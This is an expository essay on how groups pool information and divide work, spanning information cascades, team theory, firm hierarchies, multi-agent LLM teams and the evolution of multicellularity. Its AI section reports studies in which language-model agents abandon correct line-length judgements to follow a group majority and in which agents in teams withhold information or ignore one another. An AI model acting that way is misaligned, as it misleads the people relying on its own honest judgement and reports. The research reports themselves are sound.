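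A price weights opinions by the money behind them, so one rich trader can distort it. In the last two weeks before the 2012 US presidential election, a single trader on the exchange Intrade placed about a third of the money bet there on Mitt Romney. Romney's price stayed higher on Intrade than on other exchanges, and the trader lost millions. David Rothschild and Rajiv Sethi, who analysed the trades, suggested he may have wanted to make the race look closer than it was.

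A market can also discourage people from gathering information. Sanford Grossman and Joseph Stiglitz pointed out in 1980 that if prices revealed everything anyone knew, nobody would pay to learn anything new, because they could get the same information from the price for free.

### How people lose what they know

People who answer one after another can waste most of their information even when everyone reasons correctly. Suppose 101 people each have a private hint that is right 60% of the time, and each hears all the earlier answers before answering. The first two follow their hints. If they agree, the third should join them whatever the third hint is, because two hints outweigh one. Nobody can then infer the third hint from the third answer, so the fourth person and everyone after are in the same position. Economists call this an information cascade.

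The first two people are both right 36% of the time and both wrong 16%. If they disagree, their hints cancel out and the process starts again with the next two. The cascade is right in 36 cases out of 52, or 69% of the time. A majority of the same 101 people would be right 98% of the time if they voted secretly. Lisa Anderson and Charles Holt produced cascades in a laboratory in 1997 by asking students to guess, in turn, which of two urns the experimenters were drawing balls from. When the early guesses made a cascade possible, one usually formed.

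Open discussion doesn't always bring out private information. Suppose three managers at the bicycle firm are comparing two sites for a workshop. The riverside site has four advantages, which all three managers know about. The hillside site has six, but each manager knows only a different two. Each therefore arrives preferring the riverside, four advantages to two, although together they know of six for the hillside. Psychologists call this a hidden profile.

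If each of the three managers has a 30% chance of mentioning any fact she knows, a fact known to all three has a 66% chance of coming up (1 − 0.7³), while a fact known to only one has a 30% chance. On average they will hear 2.6 points for the riverside and 1.8 for the hillside, so the meeting will probably confirm their mistaken preference for the riverside.

In 1985, Garold Stasser and William Titus tested how well groups pool information by asking groups of four students to choose among three candidates for student president. When every student had all the information, 83% of the groups chose the best candidate. When each student knew only some of the best candidate's strengths, fewer than a quarter of the groups chose him. A 2012 meta-analysis of 65 studies by Li Lu, Connie Yuan and Poppy McLeod found that groups with information divided in this way, known as a hidden profile, were eight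 times less likely to find the best answer than groups with full information.

### Majority-following in language models

Groups of AI agents may copy one another too. In *AI agents can coordinate via majority-following beyond human scale* (*Science Advances*, 2026), De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia measured how strongly agents do so when they have no other information.

Each group consisted of copies of one language model. At the start, half the agents supported one option and half supported the other. The options had to have meaningless names, such as "k" and "z", because many models prefer "yes" to "no" whatever the others choose. The experimenters repeatedly picked an agent at random, showed it a list of the other agents and their current choices, and asked which option it wanted to support. Nobody told it to agree with the others, and it had no memory of earlier rounds.

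De Marzo and colleagues found that nearly all the models fit one formula:

probability of choosing k = ½ × [1 + tanh(βm)]

Here m is the share of agents supporting k minus the share supporting z, and β, called the majority force, is how strongly the agent follows the majority. If 30 of 50 agents support k and the other 20 support z, m is 0.2. An agent then chooses k 50% of the time if β is 0, about 60% if β is 1 and about 77% if β is 3. At β = 1, the agent's chance of choosing k roughly matches the 60% of agents who already support it, so a small majority doesn't tend to grow, but it does when β is above 1.

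Complete agreement requires a stronger force. Even when everyone else supports k, an agent still picks z with a probability of about e^(−2β). A group of N agents will therefore have about N × e^(−2β) dissenters at any time, which is less than one only if β is greater than ½ ln N. That threshold is about 2 for 50 agents and 3.5 for 1,000. For most of the models, β fell as the group grew, so groups above a certain size could not agree in any reasonable time.

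| Model | Approximate limit on group size |
|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 30 |
| GPT-4o | 80 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 1,000 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Above 1,000, the largest size tested |

GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku didn't reach agreement even in groups of 50. The limit for GPT-4 Turbo is uncertain, partly because the experimenters timed only one run with 1,000 agents. All these models date from 2024 or earlier, so the limits may not apply to newer ones. *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026), a follow-up by the same team and others, tested three newer models and found that β stayed level or rose slightly as groups grew from 20 to 500 agents.

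The cause of the limit is also in dispute. *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* (2026) argues that agents simply get worse at spotting a narrow majority in a long list, since they followed a large majority perfectly at every group size. But De Marzo and colleagues had found no major decline in their models' ability to count the entries in long lists. Both findings could be true if a model counts carefully when told to but reads a list less carefully when asked only for its opinion.

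The task measures agreement but not accuracy, because neither option is correct. The agents also have no private information to pool, no work to divide and nothing to gain or lose. In *Artificial intelligence agents spontaneously conform to the majority opinion* (Dolan, 2026), De Marzo says that adding goals or rewards should make coordination easier, but the experiment didn't test this. He also warns against taking the result as evidence that AI agents can already collaborate on complex tasks.

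When a question does have a correct answer, following the majority can destroy the independence that the jury theorem requires. Dolan describes another experiment in which models judged the lengths of lines perfectly when alone but began giving wrong answers after learning that a group had given them. *Do as We Do, Not as You Think* (2025) tested an agent alongside six others. In one version, Llama 3 70B conformed 69.9% of the time when all six gave the same answer and 32.6% when only three did. In another version, though, Qwen2 72B conformed more often when a single dissenter reduced the majority from six to five.

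## Dividing work and authority

Even when the members of a group share a goal, they can't all know everything. Explaining takes the speaker's time and the listener's, so the group has to settle who learns what, who tells whom and who decides. Garicano and Prat (2011) point out in *Organizational Economics with Cognitive Costs* that economists know much less about this problem than about motivating people whose goals differ.

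### What a message is worth

Jacob Marschak and Roy Radner began to develop the standard mathematical treatment, team theory, in the 1950s. A team in this sense is a group whose members share one objective but observe different things. Each member i receives a signal yᵢ, which depends on the state of the world x, and follows a rule αᵢ that turns the signal into an action. The team's expected payoff is

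E[ω(x, α₁(y₁), …, αₙ(yₙ))]

where ω is the payoff that they all want to raise. To value an arrangement, an analyst fixes who observes what, finds the best rules for that arrangement, computes the expected payoff and subtracts the cost of the communication.

Suppose the bicycle firm's sales manager hears from shops that want rush orders, and its production manager knows whether the assembly line is free. Each week there is a 50% chance that a shop wants a rush order and, independently, a 10% chance that the line is busy. An order delivered on time earns 20, and one accepted while the line is busy loses 10. If the managers never talk, the sales manager should accept every order, because each brings in 0.9 × 20 − 0.1 × 10 = 17 on average, or 8.5 a week. If she always knew whether the line was free, she would refuse orders when it was busy, and the firm would earn 0.5 × 0.9 × 20 = 9 a week on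 average. A weekly message is therefore worth 0.5, so the managers shouldn't call each other every week if a call takes up time worth 1.

They can do better by agreeing that the production manager will phone only when the line is busy. If he doesn't phone, the sales manager knows the line is free, so she has just as much information as before, and the calls cost only 0.1 a week. This is a simple case of management by exception, in which members work separately until one of them notices something abnormal.

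When the members of a team share an objective, free information can't hurt them, because they can always ignore it. Under the best set of rules, no member can improve the result by changing only their own rule. But other sets of rules can also meet this condition, so a team can get stuck with one that isn't the best. For example, designers and machinists who all work in inches might prefer millimetres, but neither group gains by switching alone.

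Team theory also qualifies the case for independent opinions. Suppose the paint shop and the advertising department each prepare for the colour they expect to be fashionable, and any forecast has a 60% chance of being right. If the bicycles sell only when both departments are right, a shared forecast succeeds 60% of the time and two independent forecasts only 36%. If it were enough for either department to be right, independent forecasts would succeed 84% of the time and a shared one still 60%. Garicano and Prat report the general result that members should have the same information when their actions need to fit together, and different information when one member's action can make up for another's.

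### Parts that can mostly run on their own

The economist Jacques Crémer used team theory to study how a firm should group its units into divisions. In his model, units in the same division can adjust deliveries between them after learning the day's conditions, while divisions have to fix deliveries to each other in advance. As Garicano and Prat explain, the best grouping makes the flow between divisions as predictable as possible. If an assembly hall gets exactly 200 wheels a day from the wheel shop but between 60 and 140 frames from the frame shop, it belongs in a division with the frame shop, even though it gets more wheels than frames.

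Herbert Simon had described a similar pattern in *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962). He called a system nearly decomposable if the components within each part interact strongly but the parts interact only weakly with one another. His example is a building with well-insulated rooms, each divided into cubicles by thin partitions. Cubicles in the same room soon reach the same temperature, while differences between rooms last much longer. To predict how one room will affect another, an engineer needs only each room's average temperature.

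Simon thought that complex systems would often have this structure because it lets them survive interruptions. He imagined two watchmakers whose watches have 1,000 parts. One has to finish a watch in a single sitting, because an unfinished watch falls apart when he puts it down. The other builds stable units of ten parts, joins ten of these into a larger unit, and joins ten of the larger units into a watch. If each step has a 1% chance of being interrupted, the first watchmaker needs about 2.3 million steps on average to finish a watch, while the second needs about 1,200.

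A group can benefit in the same way when one division can fail or change its methods without disrupting the rest. But the divisions are still weakly connected. A wheel shop that switches to a slightly wider rim may lower its own costs but leave the firm with wheels that don't fit the frames.

### When a firm replaces a market

Divisions could also trade with each other at market prices. Team theory can treat prices as one kind of message, and Groves and Radner (1972) included messages about prices and demand in their model of managers who share scarce resources. If prices convey information as well as Hayek believed, it isn't obvious why anyone should work under a manager.

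In *The Nature of the Firm* (1937), Ronald Coase explained why firms exist and what limits their size. Using a market has costs, such as finding out prices and negotiating a separate contract for each job. A manager who can direct employees avoids many of these costs, but managing has its own costs, which tend to rise as the firm takes on more activities. Coase concluded that a firm grows until organizing one more transaction inside it costs as much as leaving it to the market or to another firm.

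Suppose the bicycle firm could buy painting, wheel-building and saddle-making from outside. Searching for a supplier and negotiating would cost 12 for each activity. Managing one activity in-house would cost 5, a second would add 9 and a third would add 18. If the activities are otherwise alike, the firm should bring two in-house and buy the third.

The theory is hard to test if nobody can measure these costs separately, because any boundary could then be described as the cheapest one. Oliver Williamson later made it easier to test by linking the costs to features an outsider can observe, such as whether a supplier needs machinery that only one customer can use.

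### Easy problems below, rare ones above

Most firms also have ranks. Garicano (2000), in *Hierarchies and the organization of knowledge in production*, explains ranks as a way to save on learning. Production workers learn to solve the common problems and pass the rest up to specialists. Suppose the bicycle firm has 20 repair mechanics who each meet 100 problems a year. Teaching one person to solve one kind of problem costs 300 a year, and passing one problem to a specialist costs 10 in the two people's time.

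| Kind of problem | Cases a year | Cost if all 20 mechanics learn it | Cost if only a specialist learns it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 1,600 | 6,000 | 16,300 |
| Occasional | 300 | 6,000 | 3,300 |
| Rare | 100 | 6,000 | 1,300 |

The cheapest arrangement, at 10,600, is for the mechanics to learn the common problems and the specialist to learn the other two kinds. Teaching everyone everything would cost 18,000, and sending every problem to the specialist would cost 20,900.

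Cheaper learning and cheaper communication have opposite effects on how many problems workers handle themselves. If a searchable manual cuts the cost of learning to 100, it becomes worth teaching the mechanics the occasional problems too, for 2,000 instead of 3,100. If video calls instead cut the cost of passing on a problem to 3, a specialist with enough time could handle even the common problems for 5,100, and the mechanics would need to learn nothing. Nicholas Bloom, Luis Garicano and colleagues found a similar pattern in American and European manufacturers. Software that gave people information was associated with more autonomy for workers and plant managers, while networks that made communication easier were associated with less.

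The hierarchy makes sense only if it is hard to match problems with the people who can solve them. A mechanic who could always recognize a gear fault would go straight to the gear expert. The hierarchy also relies on mechanics recognizing which problems they can't solve. If a mechanic mistakes a cracked fork for a loose one, he won't pass the problem on.

Specialists are worth their cost because they frequently use knowledge that is expensive to acquire. Garicano and Hubbard, in *Hierarchies, Specialization, and the Utilization of Knowledge*, build a model on this idea and support it with data on thousands of American law offices in 1992. But having better managers isn't always a reason to employ more of them. Garicano and Prat describe a model by John Geanakoplos and Paul Milgrom in which a firm employs few managers if they are poor, because they don't earn their wages, and few if they are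 excellent, because a handful can find all the available savings.

### The right to decide and the power to decide

The person with the right to make a decision may not be the one who really makes it. Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole (1997) call the right to decide "formal authority" and effective control over the decision "real authority". If the owner of the bicycle firm knows nothing about welding and approves whatever the head welder recommends, she has the formal authority and he has the real authority.

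Aghion and Tirole show that a superior can gain by giving up the right to overrule. Their argument needs a small difference in goals. Suppose the owner's favourite new design would be worth 10 to her and her designer's favourite would be worth 8. Without a new design, the firm gains nothing. The owner has a 50% chance of finding her favourite by herself. The designer knows that she will discard his work whenever she does, so he makes only a modest effort and has a 40% chance of finding his. The owner can expect

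0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0.4 × 8 = 6.6

If she promises to adopt any design that he finds, he works harder and succeeds 90% of the time. She now expects

0.9 × 8 + 0.1 × 0.5 × 10 = 7.7

She gains even though she will sometimes have to adopt his design when she has found one she likes better. With these numbers, she is better off giving up control if doing so raises the designer's chance of success from 40% to more than about 53%. She would be worse off giving up control if his favourite were worth only 5 to her, since she would then expect 6 by keeping it and 5 by giving it up.

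The owner's promise not to overrule the designer is hard to keep. Once she has found a better design, she will want to overrule him, and if he expects that, he won't make the extra effort. Her promise may be more believable if she supervises so many people that she has no time to look for designs herself. Paying the designer for results is another way to get more effort from him.

### How a body divides the work

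A human body has a few hundred kinds of cell. Nearly all have the same DNA, but they use different genes. Their division of work is a little like the one in Garicano's model. Almost every cell can do the tasks that come up constantly, such as releasing energy from food and repairing its own DNA, while specialized immune cells fight unfamiliar viruses.

Bodies also develop in modules. In 1995, Georg Halder, Patrick Callaerts and Walter Gehring switched on a gene called *eyeless* in parts of fruit fly larvae that normally become legs, wings and antennae, and eyes grew there. The gene set off a process that the local cells could largely complete by themselves. It didn't specify where each lens and light-sensitive cell should go, much as a manager can order a wheel without explaining how to make one.

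Hormones and nerves link the modules in different ways. A hormone such as insulin travels through the blood to the whole body, and tissues respond to it differently. Muscle takes up more sugar, while the liver releases less. A nerve carries a fast signal to a particular place. When someone touches a hot pan, a circuit through the spinal cord pulls the hand away before the person feels pain.

Repair is mostly local. After a cut, the blood clots, and neighbouring skin cells move into the gap without instructions from the brain. Local repair can still depend on other parts of the body. Newts can regrow a lost leg, but normally not if a surgeon has cut the nerves to the stump.

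The comparison with a firm fails here because a mechanic passes a hard repair to someone who knows more about repairs, whereas the brain has no instructions for rebuilding skin. Local cells do the rebuilding, while the brain combines signals from distant parts of the body and directs movements that involve many parts at once.

### Whether delegation explains biological adaptability

Bennett (2024) argues in *Are Biological Systems More Intelligent Than Artificial Intelligence?* that organisms adapt more efficiently than today's AI because they delegate adaptation to lower levels. He measures intelligence by how little data and energy a system needs to adapt. An animal's cells, tissues and organs can all adapt, whereas a typical AI system can change its software but not its hardware. Bennett compares current AI to an inflexible bureaucracy that adapts only from the top down.

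His main theorem, which he calls the Law of the Stack, limits how adaptable one level of a system can be, given how many options the level below leaves open:

adaptability above + number of correct outputs above ≤ 2^(options left open below)

Bennett measures adaptability by how many choices a way of behaving leaves open beyond those the task requires. If the lower level leaves three options open, the level above can express at most 2³ = 8 combinations of them. Raising that limit requires loosening the constraints at the lower level.

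The theorem gives only an upper limit. Loosening the lower level makes room for more adaptability above but doesn't guarantee any. The limit also grows so fast that it may rarely matter. With 30 open options, there are already about a billion combinations, and computer hardware leaves vastly more options open. The theorem therefore doesn't show that fixed hardware is what holds AI back.

The genetic code is a counterexample from biology. It matches sequences of DNA to the building blocks of proteins, is nearly the same in all known life, and has barely changed in billions of years. Bacteria, oaks and people all evolved using this nearly fixed code. A stable lower level may even help, since the parts above can rely on it.

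Bennett's evidence is suggestive at best. He cites human brain cells in a dish that learned to play Pong from less experience than a learning program needed, but cells and programs differ in too many ways for the comparison to isolate the effect of delegation. His other cases include a drone swarm that survives the loss of any one drone because it has no leader, and armies that let field units depart from detailed orders to serve the commander's intent. He calls these thought experiments that build intuition rather than proof, and proposes testing the idea by varying which layers of a system can adapt.

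Bennett is more persuasive about the danger of too many rules. Suppose the welders can work to schedule A, B or C and the painters to B, C or D, so the two shops can agree on B or C. Head office then forbids the welders to use B and the painters to use C. Each shop can still follow two schedules, but they no longer have one in common, so each carries on by itself. Bennett compares this to cancer, in which cells stop taking part in the body's common project. He presents the comparison only as an analogy, and it is imperfect, because real cancers often begin when mutations free cells from limits on their growth.

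Team theory's answer is less sweeping than Bennett's. Delegation is worthwhile when local knowledge is valuable and hard to pass on, and when decisions in one place don't much affect decisions elsewhere. In an example from Pilgrim and colleagues, chimpanzees can hunt together, but each cracks nuts alone because handling the nut and the stone is too precise to share.

### Dividing work among AI agents

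An AI organization consists of several AI agents with different roles that communicate and work towards a common goal. Its members can share an objective more completely than a firm's employees do, so it offers a fairly clean test of how to divide work. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) reports a large test of this kind, which covered 180 combinations of model, task and structure in the first version, from December 2025, and covers 260 in the revised version.

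They used nine models: GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and GPT-5 nano from OpenAI; Gemini 2.5 Pro, 2.5 Flash and 2.0 Flash from Google; and Claude Sonnet 4.5, 4 and 3.7 from Anthropic. (Anthropic withdrew Sonnet 3.7 before the researchers could test it on the last two tasks.) Each model worked either as a single agent or in one of four kinds of team. In independent teams, the agents worked separately and a program simply joined their answers. In centralized teams, a coordinating agent divided the task and checked the results. In decentralized teams, the agents debated with one another. Hybrid teams had both a coordinator and direct contact between agents. The researchers gave single agents and teams the same total computing budget.

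| Task | Success rate of one agent | Change with independent agents | Change with central coordination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | +57% | +81% |
| Web research | 32% | −35% | 0% |
| Office tasks | 63% | −11% | −1% |
| Fixing software | 52% | −15% | −3% |
| Command-line tasks | 34% | +2% | −19% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 57% | −70% | −50% |

The changes are relative, so an 81% gain in financial analysis means the success rate rose from 35% to 63%. That task divides easily. One agent can read regulatory news while another reads company filings and a third studies operations, and the coordinator combines their findings. In the Minecraft task, each step depends on the one before. A single agent could make a stone wall by looking up the recipe, moving the stone and crafting the wall. A centralized team assigned one agent to research the recipe, another to check an inventory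 they could all already see, and a third to craft the wall. All four kinds of team did 39% to 70% worse than a single agent on this task. Across all the tasks, the average effect of using a team was almost exactly zero.

Kim and colleagues also report that independent teams amplified errors 17.2 times and centralized teams 4.4 times. These figures estimate the extra work caused by coordination failures, based on records of the agents' work, and not how many more answers were wrong. Independent teams failed only about 1.2 times as often as single agents (63% against 53%), and centralized teams failed about as often as single agents. The poor record of independent teams does not contradict Condorcet's jury theorem, because these agents never voted and nothing compared their answers.

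The study's best-known rule is that extra agents stop helping once a single agent succeeds more than about 45% of the time. The rule fitted 15 of the 16 combinations of model and task in the software and command-line tests, but the statistical evidence for it is weaker than that suggests. The result that survives the strictest check shows only that tasks that are easier for one agent are also easier for teams. The tendency for extra agents to help less as the single agent gets better is no longer statistically significant once the analysis accounts for having only six sets of tasks.

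Their model also picked the best structure for 87% of combinations it hadn't seen, but these came from the same six sets of tasks. It was much worse at predicting success rates on an entirely new kind of task. More capable models have since appeared. If the 45% rule holds, they should gain less from teamwork on these tasks but may still gain on harder ones.

In centralized teams doing web research, strong workers under a weak coordinator did better than weak workers under a strong one. This is in tension with putting the most knowledge at the top. It doesn't refute Garicano, because his specialists solve the hard problems themselves, while these coordinators mainly divided the work and checked it. But it suggests that an AI organization with one very capable member shouldn't automatically make it the manager.

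In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (2025), Mert Cemri and colleagues sorted the failures of teams of LLM agents into 14 types in three groups. Some come from how the system specifies the work, as when an agent disregards its role or fails to recognise when to stop. Others arise between agents, as when one withholds information, ignores what another has said or fails to ask about an unclear request. The rest are failures of checking, in which the team stops too early or checks the result badly or not at all. People who independently labelled the same records agreed closely on the types.

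Adding channels of communication doesn't necessarily prevent these failures. Kim and colleagues found that coordination failures such as misread messages and clashes over tasks affected 1.8% of cases in centralized teams, 3.2% in decentralized teams and 12.4% in hybrid teams, which had the most complicated rules. Agents in centralized teams were also less likely to overlook facts that had already come up, doing so in 8.3% of cases, compared with 16% to 25% for single agents.

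Liu (2026), in *The Organizational Behavior of Agentic AI*, adapts Coase's reasoning to teams of AI agents. The agents don't need to haggle over contracts, but each handover adds a burden, because one agent has to summarize its work, the next has to interpret the summary, and someone has to check that nothing important is missing. Adding an agent helps only if the gains from specialization, parallel work, different approaches and checking exceed this burden. Liu compared seven forms of organization on 8,000 simulated tasks and also ran teams of real language models. Teams that imitated human committees and chains of command often did worse when they added handovers that lost information, while teams that worked from a shared, lasting record did better. The runs with real models are more useful evidence than the simulation, which can't establish how large the burden is in practice because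 its results depend on the burden Liu built into it.

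## Tying the members' fate to the group's, and selection among groups

Team theory assumes that the members of a group already share a goal. The ancestors of an animal's cells didn't, because they lived alone and competed for food. Their descendants share a fate, which means that a member can do well only if the group does. A heart cell can't leave a failing body for a healthier one, and it gains nothing by saving its energy while the others pump.

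In 1995, the biologists John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry grouped such changes as the major evolutionary transitions. In most of them, including the origins of chromosomes and of insect colonies, things that had reproduced on their own came to reproduce only as parts of something larger.

*Evolutionary Transitions to Multicellularity* (Ratcliff, 2026) counts at least 45 separate origins of multicellular life among eukaryotes, the organisms whose cells have a nucleus, and there were more among bacteria and archaea. Forming a group seems fairly easy. Yeast, algae, bacteria and single-celled relatives of animals have all done it in laboratories within 100 to 750 generations. It is harder to explain why the members stop competing, since a cell that takes more than its share will usually leave more descendants than its neighbours.

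### Hamilton's rule

Natural selection can favour helping if the help goes to relatives. In 1964, William Hamilton worked out that a gene for helping spreads when

r × b > c

Here c is the number of offspring the helper gives up, b is the number of extra offspring the recipient has as a result, and r is their relatedness, which measures how much more likely the recipient is to carry the gene than a random member of the population, on a scale from 0 (no more likely) to 1 (certain). Relatedness is 1 between clones, 1/2 between full siblings and 1/8 between first cousins. If an animal gives up one offspring so that a full sibling can raise three more, the gene becomes more common, because 1/2 × 3 is more than 1. If the recipient is a first cousin, the gene becomes less common, because 1/8 × 3 is less than 1.

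The rule helps explain why permanently sterile insect workers evolved only in colonies whose founder had mated with a single male. In such a colony, a worker is on average as closely related to her siblings as to her own offspring, so she passes on more of her genes by helping her mother if she can raise even slightly more siblings than offspring. If the mother mates equally with two unrelated males, the worker's average relatedness to her siblings falls from 1/2 to 3/8. She would then have to raise more than four siblings for every three offspring she gave up.

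### The Price equation

George Price published a more general formula in the early 1970s. It splits a population's change into selection among groups and change within them:

W̄ × Δp̄ = Cov(Wᵢ, pᵢ) + E(Wᵢ × Δpᵢ)

For groups of equal size, the symbols mean:

- pᵢ is the share of cooperators in group i.
- Wᵢ is the fitness of group i, meaning the average number of offspring per member.
- Δpᵢ is the change in group i's share of cooperators over one generation.
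- W̄ is the average fitness of all the groups, and Δp̄ is the change in the share of cooperators in the whole population.
- Cov is the covariance, which is positive if groups with more cooperators tend to have higher fitness.
- E is the average over all groups.

Suppose there are two groups of 100, one with 80% cooperators and the other with 20%. Each member has 2 offspring plus 3 times the share of cooperators in its group, but helping leaves each cooperator with 0.5 fewer. Offspring are the same type as their parent.

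| | First group | Second group | Both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperators at the start | 80 of 100 | 20 of 100 | 100 of 200 |
| Offspring per cooperator | 3.9 | 2.1 | – |
| Offspring per non-cooperator | 4.4 | 2.6 | – |
| Cooperators one generation later | 312 of 400 | 42 of 250 | 354 of 650 |
| Change in their share | 0.80 to 0.78 | 0.20 to 0.168 | 0.50 to about 0.545 |

Cooperators lose ground in both groups and still gain overall, because the more cooperative group produces so many more offspring.

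The Price equation gives the same answer. The groups' fitnesses are 4 and 2.5, so W̄ is 3.25. Each group is 0.75 away from the average fitness and 0.3 away from the average share, so the covariance is 0.75 × 0.3 = 0.225. The change within groups contributes (4 × −0.02 + 2.5 × −0.032) / 2 = −0.08. The total is 0.145, and dividing by 3.25 gives a rise of about 0.045.

Hamilton's rule gives the same result. Each cooperator adds 0.03 offspring for each of the 100 members of its group, so b is 3. The value of c is 0.5. The average cooperator lives in a group with 68% cooperators and the average non-cooperator in a group with 32%, so r is the difference, 0.36. (Both b and r count the cooperator as one of its own beneficiaries.) Since 0.36 × 3 = 1.08 is more than 0.5, cooperation spreads. Many biologists therefore regard selection among groups and selection for helping relatives as two ways of doing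 the same calculation.

The result depends heavily on how the same 100 cooperators are distributed.

| Cooperators in the two groups | r | Overall share after one generation |
|---|---|---|
| 50% and 50% | 0 | 46.2% |
| 70% and 30% | 0.16 | 49.8% |
| 80% and 20% | 0.36 | 54.5% |
| 100% and 0% | 1 | 69.2% |

An early rise in the share of cooperators doesn't last if the same groups simply continue. In the example, the overall share peaks at about 64% after five generations. By then nearly everyone descends from the first group, where the share of cooperators is still shrinking, so the overall share falls towards zero. Cooperation lasts only if something keeps making the groups different from one another.

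Neither formula shows why one group does better than another. The Price equation holds for any population as a matter of arithmetic, so the covariance would be just as large if the first group happened to live on better soil. In 2010, Martin Nowak, Corina Tarnita and Edward Wilson argued that Hamilton's rule seldom holds and that ordinary models of natural selection make it unnecessary. More than 130 biologists signed a reply defending the theory behind it. Hamilton's rule works well in the example because every cooperator adds the same amount. If helping achieved nothing until most members joined in, b would change as cooperators spread, and biologists would have to recalculate it each generation.

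### Starting again from one cell

A bottleneck is a stage at which a new group starts from one or very few members. An elephant has trillions of cells, but it begins as a single fertilized egg. If new groups start from n founders drawn at random, and the founders' descendants are equally numerous, r averages 1/n. With the numbers above, cooperation spreads only if r is more than 1/6, which requires that groups have at most five founders.

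Suppose a mutation makes a cell divide faster and stop working for the body. If offspring grew from a thousand of the parent's cells, most offspring would inherit some mutants, and the proportion of mutants could rise a little each generation without killing the offspring at first. If each offspring grows from a single cell, its cells are either all mutants or all normal, and a body made only of mutants soon dies because none of its cells work for it.

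The bottleneck would have little effect if outside cells could join later. Most animals develop clonally, so all their cells descend from the first one by division. Apart from new mutations, the relatedness between cells, r, is then 1, and a cell spreads its genes just as well by feeding its neighbours as by dividing. A large body still produces many mutant cells during its life, so it also needs ways to suppress tumours.

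Many animals also separate the germ line, the cells that will produce eggs or sperm, from the rest of the body early in life. A fruit fly embryo does this within hours. A muscle cell can then multiply out of control and even kill the fly, but its descendants die with it. The biologist Leo Buss argued in 1987 that early separation was important because it removes most of what a cell could gain by competing. Some cancers of dogs and Tasmanian devils are exceptions, because they pass from one animal to another through mating or biting and so outlive the bodies in which they began.

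Plants show that early separation of reproductive cells from the rest of the body isn't essential. They form pollen and egg cells late, from growing tips that have already produced stems and leaves, so a mutant cell in a tip could pass its mutation to the seeds. But rigid walls keep plant cells from moving around, and a seedling usually starts from one fertilized egg.

### Organisms that form by gathering

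The slime mould *Dictyostelium discoideum* has no such bottleneck. Its amoebas live separately in soil and eat bacteria. When they begin to starve, up to about 100,000 of them gather into a slug, which crawls towards the surface and turns into a stalk with a ball of spores on top. About a fifth of the cells die to form the stalk. The others become spores, which may reach new food.

A strain can gain by cheating, sending its own cells to the spores and leaving the stalk to others. In 2000, Herbert Ennis and colleagues described a mutant that produces more than its share of spores in mixed groups, but develops badly and produces few on its own. Jennie Kuzdzal-Fick and colleagues later let slime moulds evolve in groups of largely unrelated cells, and mutants spread that could destroy the multicellular stage. These mutants couldn't spread when groups consisted of close relatives, which is unusually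 direct evidence for the value of starting from one cell. Groups of wild slime moulds usually consist of close relatives, which may be why they haven't collapsed.

Cells can form a group faster by gathering than by dividing. MeteoWeb's *Rivoluzione evolutiva* (2026) reports on *Choanoeca flexa*, a single-celled relative of animals that lives in small seaside pools on Curaçao. As a pool dries and gets saltier, its sheets of cells break up into dormant single cells. When water returns, the cells can form new sheets by dividing, which takes hours per division, or by joining together, which takes minutes. They prefer to join cells of their own strain, which they probably recognize by proteins on the cell surface. This preference gives them some of the protection of clonal growth.

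Cheats may even have helped to create new individuals. Veit (2026), in *Evolution of Multicellularity*, points out that selection among groups can't explain how groups first came to reproduce, because it can't begin until they do. He draws on experiments by Katrin Hammerschmidt, Paul Rainey and colleagues with bacteria that glue themselves together into floating mats. Some mutants stop making the glue and live off the others, and if they become too common, the mat falls apart. But these cheats can leave and found new mats, if some of their descendants start making glue again. The experimenters selected mats that persisted through this cycle, and the success of the mats gradually became separate from the success of their cells. The cheats had become something like a germ line, although the experimenters had set up the cycle that made this useful.

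### Snowflake yeast

The longest experiments on this transition use baker's yeast, which normally lives as single cells. Ratcliff, Denison and colleagues (2012), in *Experimental evolution of multicellularity*, grew ten populations in shaken tubes. Each day they let the tubes stand for 45 minutes and moved only the bottom 100 microlitres to fresh medium. After the first week, they spun the tubes in a centrifuge for ten seconds instead of letting them stand. Clusters sink faster than single cells, so the routine favoured yeast that stuck together.

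After 60 transfers, branched clusters shaped like snowflakes dominated all ten populations. They were 34% fitter than single cells under this routine. Without the settling step, they seemed about 10% less fit, though that difference could be chance (p = 0.06). The clusters formed because daughter cells stayed attached to their mothers after division, and the researchers never saw separate cells join.

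*Origins of multicellular evolvability in snowflake yeast* traces this shape to the loss of a single gene, *ACE2*. A cluster reproduces when crowding inside it strains the bonds between cells until a branch snaps off. All the cells in the branch descend from the one at its base, which makes that cell a genetic bottleneck even though the branch has many cells. As a result, a new mutation is soon carried by every cell in some clusters. The paper points out that this prevents conflict within the cluster without any special defence against cheats.

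Selection then began to change the clusters as wholes. Ratcliff and colleagues took yeast that already formed snowflakes and gave some populations only 5 minutes to settle and others 15 or 25. After 35 more transfers, the 5-minute populations settled 20% faster, and their clusters grew to more than twice the ancestors' size before reproducing. The size at which a cluster breaks up is a trait of the cluster rather than of any single cell, so it makes sense to say that selection acted on clusters.

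Some cells also began to die in places that helped the cluster reproduce. Among offspring with at least one dead cell, the cell at the breaking point was dead 76% of the time, compared with the 6% expected by chance. An offspring was about 40% of its parent's size after 14 transfers and less than 20% after 60, so a cluster could produce more of them. When the researchers used acetate to kill more cells in the early clusters, those clusters also produced smaller offspring.

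Selection that rewards large clusters can favour cell death, even though cell death breaks the clusters up. *Geometry Shapes Evolution of Early Multicellularity* explains that, given the way the clusters branch, more cell death can increase the number of both clusters and cells in the long run. Cells deep inside a big cluster may also run short of food, so small offspring grow faster. The sacrifice was modest, as dying cells never made up more than 2% of any strain.

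#### Thousands of generations later

In 2018, a team that included Ratcliff began a longer experiment with snowflake yeast that already lacked *ACE2*. Bozdag, Zamani-Dahaj and colleagues (2023) report its first 600 daily rounds, or about 3,000 generations, in *De novo evolution of macroscopic multicellularity*. Five of the fifteen populations couldn't use oxygen, and all five evolved clusters visible to the naked eye.

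| Populations without oxygen use | Ancestor | After 600 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Average radius of a cluster | 16 µm | 434 µm |
| Cells in a cluster | about 100 | about 450,000 |
| Length of a cell relative to its width | 1.2 | 2.7 |
| Toughness, in joules per cubic metre | as low as 9 | more than 600,000 |

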